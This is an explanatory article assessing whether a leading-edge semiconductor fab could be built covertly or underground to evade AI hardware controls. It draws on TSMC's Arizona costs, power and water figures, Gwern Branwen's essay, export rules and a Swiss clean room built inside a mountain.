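# Can a Leading-Edge Chip Factory Be Hidden or Built Underground?

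## What a chip factory is and what hiding one would mean

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Very few companies run fabs at the leading edge, meaning the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume production at a given time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that one of them, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), does about 90% of the world's advanced production.

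That concentration has drawn the interest of people who want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through its hardware. Large AI systems need great numbers of specialised chips, and chips, unlike software, come from a handful of buildings where someone could count them. This approach fails if a government or company can build another fab unnoticed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of proposals for international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build covertly. They spend only a few sentences on this and give no figures. No secret leading-edge fab is publicly known, which is consistent with their judgement but would also be true if one were well hidden.

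### How a fab makes a chip

Chipmakers build a circuit in patterned layers, one on top of another. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), written for ASML, the Dutch company whose machines do the printing, describes the cycle. It starts with a wafer, usually 300 mm across, that a supplier has sliced from a bar of very pure silicon and polished. One machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when exposed to light. In the printing step, called lithography, a machine projects a reduced image of the layer's pattern from a master plate onto the resist. Developing washes part of the resist away, and gases or chemical baths etch the pattern into the film underneath.

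For some layers, an implanter also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which creates the transistors, the chip's switches. Between some steps, a machine polishes the wafer flat again, which the University of Vermont's *Chip fabrication* calls planarization. Then the cycle repeats. A chip has dozens of layers, and Li puts the whole process at thousands of steps, which can take more than three months.

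Lithography determines how small the features can be. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and print finer patterns in fewer steps. A fab without EUV can still make small features by printing and etching the same layer in two or four passes, but this takes more work and leaves more room for error. The industry calls each generation of process a node and names it in nanometres (7 nm, 2 nm), but the number is a label and need not match the size of any part of the chip.

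All of this happens in a clean room, a hall with tightly controlled dust, temperature, humidity and vibration. One stray particle can destroy a transistor or short a metal line, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*. Each such flaw lowers the yield, the share of working chips on a wafer.

The clean room takes up only one floor of the building. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab as 70 feet tall, with four levels. Fans above the clean room keep its air free of particles. The level below the clean room holds pumps, transformers and pipes, and the level below that holds the main electrical panels, chillers and compressors. Intel counts about 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. Building a fab takes three to five years and 6,000 construction workers, who dig out more than a million cubic metres of soil and rock. Intel puts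 the cost at about $10 billion, which is low for a leading-edge plant now.

Engineers measure a fab's size in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process. TSMC planned to start its 2 nm process at five facilities within a year, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* calculates a capacity of around 90,000 wafer starts per month by the end of that year. The same article estimates that Intel's Fab 52, built for a competing process, can start about 40,000 per month at full capacity.

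### Why AI chips need more than one kind of plant

To become AI chips, the processors on a finished wafer still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, both of which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one module. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough.

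A secret logic fab, one that makes processors, would produce parts of little use for large AI systems without memory and a packaging line. Memory is also the more expensive part. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 it made up 63% of what the big American designers spent on components, compared with 13 or 14% for processors. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until new US export controls effectively closed that market around the end of 2024. Anyone hiding a logic fab would therefore also need a supply of memory, whether from a stockpile, smuggling or a second plant.

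AI processors, however, use relatively few logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers. That is roughly 400,000 wafers, or 33,000 a month, which is less than the capacity of Intel's one fab. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. An undeclared batch of AI processors would be hard to find among all those wafers, at least until it reached a packaging plant.

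### The rules a hidden fab might evade

US export controls already cover both chips and the machines that make them. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, revised the restrictions on advanced computing items and chipmaking equipment together. A month later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covered the customers of known fabs. It set out checks for foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, and for the companies that package the chips.

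Those checks rest on a presumption that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), manufacturers have had fewer ways to show this since 19 November 2026 when the designer lacks approved status. The bureau has also loosened some controls. In January 2026 it moved certain chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

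The Netherlands also controls exports of chipmaking machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. ASML has shipped none of these to China, and Dutch controls have covered some DUV machines since 2023, as IO+ reported in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to align their DUV rules with American ones and would threaten the servicing of machines that Chinese fabs already own. The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). IO+ estimates that yields would degrade after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. The need for servicing makes secrecy harder, because a fab running on bought machines has to either stay in touch with people who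 know where the machines are or learn to maintain them without that help.

International agreements to track or cap AI chips exist only as proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of these proposals and find that six would track chip production and two would cap it.

What an evader has to hide depends on the kind of rule. US export controls do not forbid a Chinese company from owning a fab in China, so the company would have to hide how it got its machines or whom it makes chips for. Under a treaty with production caps, an evader would have to hide any undeclared chips or fabs, because both would be violations.

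### Four meanings of "hidden"

A covert fab is a chip factory that regulators do not know exists. Its builders must hide every part of the project, from the excavation to the machine deliveries and the payroll, until the fab shuts down.

A disguised fab is in plain view, but someone has misstated its owner, purpose or product. Satellite images do not help much, so an investigator needs company records or information from an engineer.

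Diversion means that a fab regulators know about makes chips it does not declare, or sends chips to users it does not declare. It requires no new building. The November 2026 rule on foundries' customers is aimed at diversion.

A hardened fab is built to survive attack, whether or not anyone knows where it is. Hardening is meant to keep an opponent from destroying the fab as a last resort.

People often treat these four as one when they picture a fab inside a mountain. Rock overhead can help conceal or protect a fab, but it doesn't hide the heap of excavated rock outside or the sales records of the company that supplied the machines. A state that controls its own territory may not need secrecy if it can make the plant difficult enough to bomb. Each of the real cases discussed below tests one or more of the four. They include a Swiss clean room in a mountain, Iran's Fordow plant, a secret lithography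 project in Shenzhen and the fabs linked to Huawei.

### Gwern Branwen's case against the covert fab

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from about 2012 with later additions, the independent writer Gwern Branwen considered whether a chip factory, or fab, could be hidden. Moore's law is the long trend towards more transistors on a chip and cheaper computing. Branwen wanted to know whether states could delay software emulations of the human brain by regulating the fabs behind that trend, which would work only if there were few fabs and nobody could secretly replace them.

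Branwen argues that special construction, power, water and scale would make it difficult to build a competitive underground fab covertly. Most of the supporting details come from Intel. One site had 400,000 square feet of clean room. Fabs could need 40 miles of pipe for ultrapure water and draw 55 to 65 megawatts of power. Intel used so much cement that it built cement plants on its sites, and it brought in a crane for one project in about 250 truckloads. Costs were also rising steeply, and the number of companies able to keep up had fallen from 20 at the 130 nm node to five at 22 and 20 nm.

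These details are good evidence that a fab is conspicuous, but weaker evidence that an observer would recognise it as a fab. Writing about data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 10 megawatts is visible to the utility but resembles the load of a smelter, paper mill, chemical plant or ordinary data centre. Fewer facilities draw 60 megawatts, but some do. Power and water use therefore make it much harder to hide a fab's existence, but only a little harder to disguise it as another kind of facility.

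The answer also depends a good deal on what "competitive" means. Branwen argues that fabs are centralised because manufacturers' costs fall and their work improves as they make more chips, so a small secret producer would be expensive and slow to improve. That would deter a business, but a government that wanted a fixed number of chips might pay anyway. The fab might not stay worth the money for long, though. Branwen quotes a 2003 paper in which the US senator Joseph Lieberman warned that if the Pentagon built its own fab while the industry's best research moved abroad, the plant would not keep up past the next generation or two. A secret fab would have the same trouble keeping up, and it could not recruit openly.

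Branwen's essay is pessimistic about hardening fabs against attack. In 2010 a voltage dip of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba–SanDisk memory fab cut its output for the quarter by 20%, and Branwen infers that shock waves too weak to breach a bunker might still ruin what was inside. Estimates of the extra cost range from 25% for ordinary underground construction to more than 500% for a structure that could withstand bunker-busting bombs, which is too wide a range to support much of a conclusion. Branwen was also nearly certain that no state would ever bomb fabs to delay AI, and if that is right, money spent on hardening them would be wasted.

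The most original part of the essay is about how people make other forbidden goods. Branwen observes that counterfeit electronics come from legitimate factories, not secret ones. Some of these factories are devoted to counterfeiting with the approval of local authorities, and others run undeclared shifts when the plant is supposedly idle. When production needs expensive equipment, cheats use equipment that already exists. This strongly suggests that diverting existing fabs deserves more worry than building covert ones, though it does not prove that a leading-edge fab could be used this way. Intel's fabs run around the clock and a wafer spends months on the line, so there is no idle shift to use. Undeclared wafers would have to move through the fab among the declared ones, past hundreds of employees and their records.

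Clandestine drug laboratories turn out many tons of product, but they are small and their chemistry is old. Chemists worked out how to make heroin more than a century ago, and people cook methamphetamine in bathrooms. Production is easy to hide when it can be split into small, cheap units, and a fab with 1,200 tools can't be split that way. Branwen notes, however, that even the crude bulk processing of heroin and cocaine takes place in lawless areas under cartel protection. These larger operations rely on somebody powerful to keep the police away, and a state could do that for a fab far better than a cartel does for a laboratory.

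The obstacle to making biological weapons is skill. Branwen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked with sarin. It had money and facilities that observers called sophisticated, and it wanted bacterial and even nuclear weapons, but it produced only nerve agents and a package bomb. It also planned to manufacture 1,000 AK-47-type rifles, a famously simple design, but made only one working prototype. Branwen uses the case to show the importance of tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot get from documents. Chipmaking requires a great deal of it.

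But a secret fab would more likely have a government behind it than a cult like Aum or criminals like drug cartels and counterfeiters. A government could hire experienced engineers and wait years for results. From the 1970s, the Soviet Union ran a very large biological weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, in breach of a treaty it had signed. Many of the buildings were in plain sight, but the West learned the programme's true extent only when senior scientists defected. Branwen overlooks this programme in writing that no covert laboratory had yet produced weaponised bacteria.

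## What TSMC's Arizona fabs cost

A government that had hired its engineers and was prepared to wait would still have to pay for the fab. The best public evidence on the price comes from TSMC's leading-edge fabs north of Phoenix, Arizona, which the company has been building openly since 2021 with U.S. government support.

### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC announced a single Arizona fab in May 2020. By TSMC's account, the project has since grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, mostly because the company kept adding fabs.

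| Announced | Total | Fabs | Total divided by fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | 1 | $12 billion |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | 2 | $20 billion |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | 3 | $22 billion |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 6 | $27.5 billion |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | 10 | $26.5 billion |

The figures in the last column are rough because the $265 billion also pays for two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026), as did the earlier $165 billion. The totals are also planned spending, and most of these fabs do not exist yet. TSMC declined to say when it would spend the latest $100 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at a ground-breaking on 4 December 2026, but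 a company spokesperson said the total had not changed, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*.

Still, the average fits an independent estimate. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* puts the cost of a 2 nm fab with about 20,000 wafer starts a month at $25 billion to $35 billion. The Arizona fabs are probably a little larger. AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act* estimates about 25,000 wafer starts a month for each, based on clean rooms roughly twice the usual size.

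One Arizona fab could have supplied about three-quarters of the 33,000 logic wafers a month that the four big American AI chip designers used in 2025. A government that wanted fewer chips could build a smaller fab, but the cost would not fall in proportion.

### Where the money goes

The clearest breakdown comes from TSMC's application for a tax break on a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas. Tom's Hardware reports that the $22.6 billion budget includes $8.60 billion (38%) for buildings and other real property and $14.02 billion (62%) for machinery and equipment. In 2021, Samsung planned a similar split for a $17 billion Texas fab, with $6 billion (35%) for structures and real estate, according to Community Impact's *Letter from comptroller shows state support for Samsung semiconductor facility* (2021). *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center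 for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the shell (the buildings without the production machines) at 20 to 40%.

The clean room and its supporting services are harder to price because TSMC's equipment figure includes clean-room systems, power, air conditioning, water and gas. The machines that process wafers must therefore account for somewhat less than 62%.

The machines are still the largest cost because each wafer passes through them so many times. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and puts each through 2,000 steps, the low end of the "thousands" that ASML describes, performs 40 million wafer-steps a month, or about 55,000 an hour. If the average machine handles 50 wafers an hour, the fab needs about 1,100 machines, close to the 1,200 that Intel counts in a typical plant. The inputs are rough, but they explain why a fab needs around a thousand machines. A small fab is poor value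 because a builder who wants fewer chips can buy fewer copies of each machine but still needs at least one of every kind.

Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that a single lithography machine already cost $40 million in 2009. Wages matter much less. Branwen quotes a 2005 study by Brown and Linden that put labour at under 10% of costs in American fabs using 300 mm wafers, so building in a low-wage country saves little.

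The equipment list for Texas also includes a shop for making masks, the master plates for lithography. Every new chip design needs its own set of masks, one per layer. A secret fab would need its own mask shop or would have to show its designs to an outside supplier.

The order of spending has some bearing on secrecy. TSMC would spend the whole building budget from 2027 to 2029. Equipment spending would begin in 2029 and reach $9.05 billion in 2030 alone. For the first two years, the project's accounts would look like those of any other big construction job. A builder can also get quite far at this stage for little money. Intel stopped work on its Fab 42, which was projected to cost more than $10 billion, after about $1 billion of construction. The expensive part comes later, when the builder has to deal with the companies that make the machines.

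### Rock's law

Waiting for fabs to get cheaper would not help. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of chipmaking tools doubles every four years and that the cost of a fab doubles with it. Some people call it Moore's second law because Gordon Moore first spoke about it publicly in the mid-1990s. In 2004, the investor Steve Jurvetson gave a steeper version, in which the cost of a fab doubles every three years.

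In Branwen's list of past fabs, a new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC's Fab 15 in Taiwan cost more than $9.3 billion in 2012. If costs had doubled every four years from 1998, a new fab would cost $192 billion in 2026, or nearly $1 trillion if they had doubled every three years. The actual cost of a 2 nm fab is somewhere between the $22.6 billion of the Texas plan and the $35 billion at the top of Tom's Hardware's range. Costs have therefore doubled every six or seven years since 1998, or every eight to ten years after adjusting for inflation.

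So fab costs have risen, as the law predicts, but much more slowly. One reason is that the machines got faster. In a 2003 article that Branwen quotes, Ross reported that the price of a fab had stayed at about $2 billion since the late 1990s, while its output rose because machines that once handled 20 wafers an hour now handled 40 or 50.

Fab costs are also hard to compare because TSMC often gives one fab number to a group of buildings. TechNode's *TSMC's new Fab 25 set to produce A14 chips by 2028* (2025) puts the cost of Fab 25 in Taiwan at about $49 billion, which would suggest a sudden return to Rock's law if it were a single plant like those in Arizona. Branwen thought that a single fab might cost more than $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. The only project near that price is Elon Musk's proposed Terafab, which could cost $119 billion with all its expansions, according to Tom's Hardware's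 *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas*.

For a government that wants to stay at the leading edge, the pace of new nodes may be a bigger problem than the price of any one fab. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025 and expects to start on its next full node, A14, in 2028. Its Texas fab would open in 2031 at 2 nm or better. If it opened at 2 nm, it would already be at least a generation old, even though TSMC faces fewer obstacles than anyone else.

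### Steel, workers and time

The best figures for the physical size of the job come from Intel's Fab 42, also in Arizona. According to Intel's description, which Branwen quotes, it required 24,000 tons of steel reinforcing bar and 21,000 tons of structural steel. A crane lifted roof trusses of about 300 tons each. Contractors dug out 875,000 cubic yards (about 670,000 cubic metres) of earth. The project was to take 10.5 million hours of labour, equivalent to more than 5,000 people working full time for a year.

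TSMC's projects seem to need more construction workers. In the consultant's model filed with the Texas application, construction employs an average of 9,841 workers a year from 2027 to 2029, with a peak of 18,134. The model supports a request for a tax break, so the consultant had some reason to estimate high. In Arizona, NIST, the US standards agency that administers the federal chip subsidies, cites an estimate of over 20,000 construction jobs for three fabs, but that is an accumulated total, not the number on site at one time. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* reports that, according to the White House, the wider expansion now supports more than 12,000 jobs.

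The project also required construction well beyond the building. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) describes a site of 1,129 acres, nearly all of it undeveloped desert when TSMC bought it in December 2020. TSMC moved the power lines that crossed the site and built a concrete drainage channel more than 300 feet wide to keep floodwater out. Builders put in three main roads, and the city of Phoenix laid water and sewer lines and installed a pumping station.

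TSMC based the design of its Arizona fabs on Fab 18, its existing plant in Tainan, Taiwan. Under a rule it calls "copy exact", the new buildings reproduce Fab 18 as closely as the site and local codes allow. TSMC also tries to use the same machine models and material suppliers. A newcomer, whether building secretly or openly, would have to design its fab without such a plant to copy.

| Arizona fab | Process | Construction began | Machines arrive | Volume production |
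|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4 nm | April 2021 | from 2022 | late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3 nm | February 2022 | late 2026 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Fab 3 | 2 nm or better | April 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | by 2030 (planned in 2024) |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that site preparation for a fourth fab had begun by July 2026. The December ceremony marked the start of a fifth phase.

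Fab 1 took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. TSMC had aimed for 2024, but in July 2023 its then chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that the site had too few workers skilled in installing fab equipment, and he moved the date to 2025. The fab was processing test wafers by April 2024 and began volume production late that year, ahead of the revised date. TSMC had machines on site in 2022 but needed about two years to install and tune enough of them to make chips in quantity.

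Fab 2 will have taken about five and a half years, but this is little evidence of how fast anyone can build, because TSMC set its pace by demand. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC had planned to start production there in 2028 and moved the date forward because its American customers wanted chips sooner.

Fabs are generally built faster in Taiwan than in the United States. VerWey used an industry database of 635 new-site fabs from 1990 to 2020 to measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production. From 2010 to 2020, the average was 642 days in Taiwan and 918 in the United States, a difference of about nine months. The American average had been 665 days in the 1990s. China averaged 675 days in the 2010s. It built 95 fabs, compared with 22 in the United States, so one more fab in China would not be unusual in itself.

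These averages include many plants much simpler than a leading-edge one. TSMC applied for a permit to build Fab 25 in Taiwan in October 2025 and plans to start volume production there in the second half of 2028, about three years after applying. Arizona's Fab 1 took longer than that, but not dramatically longer.

VerWey blames American permitting for part of the gap, and the Arizona project offers some support for this. The site needed more than 600 permits, for matters ranging from the structure to hazardous materials, and TSMC obtained many of them in stages during construction. Work on Fab 3 began within hours of the permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*, so the company was presumably waiting for it. A state building in secret could waive its own permits. But VerWey counts only from the start of construction, so Taiwan's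 642 days are a fair guide to how long building and fitting out take once permits are granted. Secrecy would not shorten that period, and a ban on open recruitment would make a labor shortage like TSMC's harder to fix.

### Electricity and water

NIST's assessment also gives the expected daily needs of the first three Arizona fabs at full production, based on measurements at the Tainan plant. Converted to more familiar units, they are:

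| | One fab | Three fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, average | 119 megawatts | 356 megawatts |
| City water | 18 to 26 million litres a day | 65 million litres a day |
| Wastewater | 14 to 21 million litres a day | 52 million litres a day |
| Natural gas, as heat | 17 megawatts | 52 megawatts |

The electricity figure is about twice the 55 to 65 megawatts that Branwen found for an older fab, and newer plants may need even more. The finished campus would use about 1.9 gigawatts, as much as 300,000 homes, according to a filing with the state's utility regulator reported in KJZZ's *Document shows TSMC could use as much energy as 300,000 homes* (2026). Divided among ten fabs, that is about 190 megawatts each, although the packaging plants and the research centre would use some of it.

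The finished campus would be an enormous load for the local grid, equal to about a fifth of the highest demand ever recorded by Arizona Public Service, the utility that supplies TSMC. ABC15's *Who pays as U.S. data center boom puts pressure on the power* reports that record, 9,164 megawatts on 2 August 2026, and also describes two proposed data-centre projects west of Phoenix that could draw up to 3,300 megawatts between them. In 2012 few industrial sites nearby would have matched a 120-megawatt fab in size, but the AI boom has since added many.

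The power supply must also be very steady. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung, NXP and Infineon chip factories shut for several weeks, and VerWey puts Samsung's loss alone at over $270 million. In Arizona, the utility is installing backup diesel generators for Fab 2 and its support buildings.

The three fabs' water would be enough for about 57,000 households, according to *Arizona's Semiconductor Boom Sparks Environmental Concerns*. Fabs use much of their water to rinse wafers between steps. The rinse water must be ultrapure, so a treatment plant first removes the minerals, organic matter and particles that would otherwise stay on the silicon.

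About 80% of the water the Arizona fabs take from the city leaves as wastewater. TSMC plans a reclamation plant, due by June 2028, that should let the site recycle at least 95% of its water. Two fabs with the same output can therefore take very different amounts of water from a river or a city main, which makes water use a less reliable sign of a fab than electricity use.

### Gases, chemicals and the suppliers next door

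A fab uses so much of a few gases, such as nitrogen, that trucks are a poor way to deliver them. Nitrogen keeps air and moisture away from wafers and flushes out machines. TSMC's two bulk-gas suppliers are building their own plants at the western end of the Arizona site.

Other gases arrive in small quantities and are much more dangerous. Some carry arsenic or tungsten to the wafer, and others etch patterns into it. The fab also needs acids and bases to etch and clean, solvents for lithography, and metal compounds for the wiring. The site plan includes a bulk specialty-gas system, separate buildings where lorries unload chemicals, and another building for hazardous waste. The on-site treatment works has separate systems for fluoride, ammonia, sulphuric acid and tetramethylammonium hydroxide, the chemical that develops photoresist. Few other factories would produce that combination of waste,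 so an inspector could learn more from it than from a power bill.

A large stockpile would reduce deliveries of only some materials, because many have a limited shelf life, as VerWey notes. A fab therefore still depends on its suppliers, and VerWey lists nearby land for them among the basic requirements of a site, along with water, power and skilled workers. TSMC chose Phoenix partly because the city already had a semiconductor industry.

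Toolmakers also have to be nearby. TSMC says the first machines to reach Arizona included tools from Applied Materials, ASM, ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. According to VerWey, one EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers and fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Specialists then have to assemble it. A fab therefore needs an international airport within reach, but far enough away that vibration from traffic does not disturb the machines.

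### Who could afford one

TSMC can easily afford a single fab. The company raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion. If a $30 billion fab takes four years to build, it costs an average of $7.5 billion a year, or about 12% of that budget. Chen reports that Fab 1 is already contributing to profits. Customers are therefore helping to pay for the next fabs.

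For most other companies, building one fab risks the whole business. Branwen notes that some people partly blame a German fab for the financial decline of AMD, which once made its own processors. Intel and Micron shared the cost of a memory fab when it was only $3 billion. A company building in secret would be worse off than any of these because it could not advertise for customers and would struggle to explain the spending to its lenders.

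Governments usually pay only part of a fab's cost. For the first three Arizona fabs, Washington offered up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The grants are about a tenth of the $65 billion investment. A federal tax credit is far more generous and can return 35% of qualifying spending, but TSMC still has to provide most of the money.

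A state with a secret fab would have to pay the full cost. In an economy of about $20 trillion a year, roughly the size of China's, $7.5 billion a year is 0.04% of national output, and a finance ministry could hide it in the defence budget. In an economy of $1 trillion, about the size of Switzerland's, it is 0.75%, the scale of a major national programme. North Korea's output is probably around $30 billion a year, so one fab would take a quarter of its output for four years. These figures exclude the cost of the memory and packaging plants that an AI chip also needs, and of the next fab once this one is outdated.

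A large state could pay for a fab in secret much more easily than it could equip one. Governments have hidden spending on this scale before. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by 1945, which Branwen puts at $29 billion in today's money, almost exactly the price of one 2 nm fab. The project employed 130,000 people, and most Americans didn't know its purpose until August 1945, although Soviet spies did. However, the United States could build or buy nearly everything it needed at home, under wartime censorship. A fab builder today has to spend more than half the budget on equipment, and the most advanced machines come from a few companies, mostly American, Dutch or Japanese, that are subject to export controls.

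## The ESPROS fab, a clean room inside a Swiss mountain

A fab's building can take up to two-fifths of the budget. A state can construct it without help from foreign toolmakers, and could put it underground. ESPROS Photonics, a Swiss maker of light-sensing chips, has done something close to this at Sargans, in the Rhine valley, where it dug a cavern into the Gonzen mountain. The plant works, but most of the steps that turn a blank wafer into chips seem to happen elsewhere.

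### A cavern in the Gonzen

Beat De Coi started ESPROS in late 2006 because he could not find good enough chips for the sensors that his earlier company made for automatic doors and lifts. A year later, ESPROS Photonics' *Sargans gets new microchip plant* (2007) announced a plant that would bring hundreds of jobs, with construction to begin that November. The budget was CHF 120 million (about $100 million at the time), but the final cost may have been different. The company has stayed small. A job advertisement from about 2025, ESPROS Photonics' *Senior semiconductor technology expert*, mentions a little over 70 employees at the Swiss headquarters.

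Amberg Engineering, which proposed and designed the cavern, says it is 100 m long, 18 m wide and 18 m high, and that there is also a smaller one. The geology was difficult, and the rock overhead was thin in places. The engineers also had to protect a nearby chapel from strong vibrations.

*Made in Switzerland...inside a mountain* (Hewett, 2011) describes a 2,700 m² clean room in the mountain and another of 500 m² for the later stages of production. The main cavern's floor is only 1,800 m², so the larger clean room must have more than one level or extend beyond that cavern. *Heureka!* (Swissmem, 2023), an issue of the Swiss engineering association's magazine, describes the clean rooms as only partly built into the rock.

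ESPROS went underground mainly to save money. Enrico Marchesi, its head of marketing and sales in 2011, told Hewett that solid rock made expensive protection against outside vibration unnecessary. The air in the mountain stays at 14°C all year, which makes the clean room's climate cheaper to control. The company did not have to buy the land either, and paid only small royalties like those for a mine. It also sold the excavated rock to the construction industry for a seven-digit sum. That sum is believable, since a million francs works out at about 11 francs a tonne for the nearly 90,000 tonnes that the main cavern alone would have yielded.

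De Coi told Swissmem that the company built inside the rock because the soft ground around Sargans spreads vibration from every train and lorry. On firmer ground, the company would have had less reason to build underground.

ESPROS did not build inside the mountain for secrecy. It held an open day in September 2011, and Beutler photographed chip testing there for a press agency (*SCHWEIZ ESPROS*, 2013). Swissmem's reporter thought the headquarters looked at first like an ordinary concrete building among farms. A passer-by might not guess what is inside, but customers, contractors and neighbours have known from the start.

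### What the plant makes

In 2011 a partner foundry still processed ESPROS's wafers. The company itself did the testing, packaging and work on the backs of the wafers, and it hoped to have the mountain fab fully running within two years.

Later evidence suggests that the main stages of production never moved into the mountain. Image Sensors World's *Espros Ports its CCD on CMOS Process to TSMC Fab* (2017) reports that in 2017 the company finished an 18-month project to adapt its process to SSMC, a fab affiliated with TSMC. De Coi said in *Espros, Taiwan Semiconductor Finalize Mass Production Contract* (2017) that the aim was a supply chain that could keep up with the industry's growth. A company with its own working production line would have had less need for this. In 2023 Swissmem reported that ESPROS used the cavern for tests. The job advertised in 2025 involves dealing with external foundries,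 improving the company's own "backside and coating processing" and, if necessary, moving production to a new foundry.

*Swiss Precision in Semiconductor Production*, advertising from another Swiss chipmaker, EM Microelectronic, calls the company's plant the only semiconductor fabrication facility in Switzerland, which would also mean that ESPROS does not have one. This is weak evidence, because Swissinfo's *Swiss chip industry fuelled by research, not cash windfalls* lists Hitachi Energy as a Swiss chip producer too.

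ESPROS itself thins the wafers to 50 micrometres, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper, so that light can enter from the back, according to its process description, *Photonic CMOS*. The wafers then get an electrical contact and an anti-reflective coating on that side before testing, cutting and packaging. This work requires clean rooms and skilled people, but it avoids most of the long cycle of lithography, etching and deposition that makes a fab so large.

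The chips also use old technology. ESPROS makes them on 200 mm wafers with a 150 nm process that uses 36 masks. Leading manufacturers reached that level around 2000, about a dozen generations before 2 nm. ESPROS was still promoting a version of the process in 2022 (Image Sensors World, *ESPROS Presents OHC15L Process*, 2022). The process suits light sensors, which do not need tiny transistors, but it means the Sargans fab has never had to meet the demands of a leading-edge line.

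ESPROS is therefore good evidence that a small company can afford to build clean rooms in a mountain and use them for years. It is much weaker evidence about a complete fab. Assessing that requires examining how rock would affect each requirement of a fab's clean room.

### Clean air

A cubic metre of ordinary indoor air can contain tens of millions of particles half a micrometre (µm, a thousandth of a millimetre) or larger. The international standard ISO 14644-1 grades clean rooms by how many particles remain in the air, and each step up in class number allows ten times as many. For class N, the limit on particles of D micrometres or larger is 10^N × (0.1/D)^2.08 per cubic metre.

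| ISO class | Older US class | Particles of 0.1 µm or more per m³ | Particles of 0.5 µm or more per m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10 | effectively none |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 35 |
| 5 | 100 | 100,000 | 3,520 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 35,200 |

Hewett describes the large ESPROS clean room as class 1 in the older American system, which counted particles per cubic foot. That corresponds to ISO 3. The smaller room is class 1,000, or ISO 6.

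In the cleanest rooms, fans push air down through filters that cover the ceiling, typically at about 0.4 metres a second. The air carries particles out through holes in the floor before they can settle, then returns to the ceiling to be filtered again. If all 2,700 m² at ESPROS worked this way, the filters would handle more than 1,000 m³ of air a second, enough to fill the main cavern in 30 seconds.

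The surrounding rock does very little to keep a clean room clean, because most of the particles in a working clean room come from the people and machines inside it. Bare rock also sheds dust and lets in water, so the builder has to put a sealed building inside the cavern. Cleanliness then depends on the same fans and filters as on the surface.

Sealed wafer carriers have made the cleanliness of the hall less critical. In modern fabs, 300 mm wafers travel in boxes called front-opening unified pods, which hold up to 25 wafers and dock with machines that have their own clean enclosures. The air around the wafers can be close to ISO 1 while the air in the hall is only ISO 5 or 6. This would help an underground builder as much as any other. Some supporters of small fabs build on it to claim that clean rooms are unnecessary.

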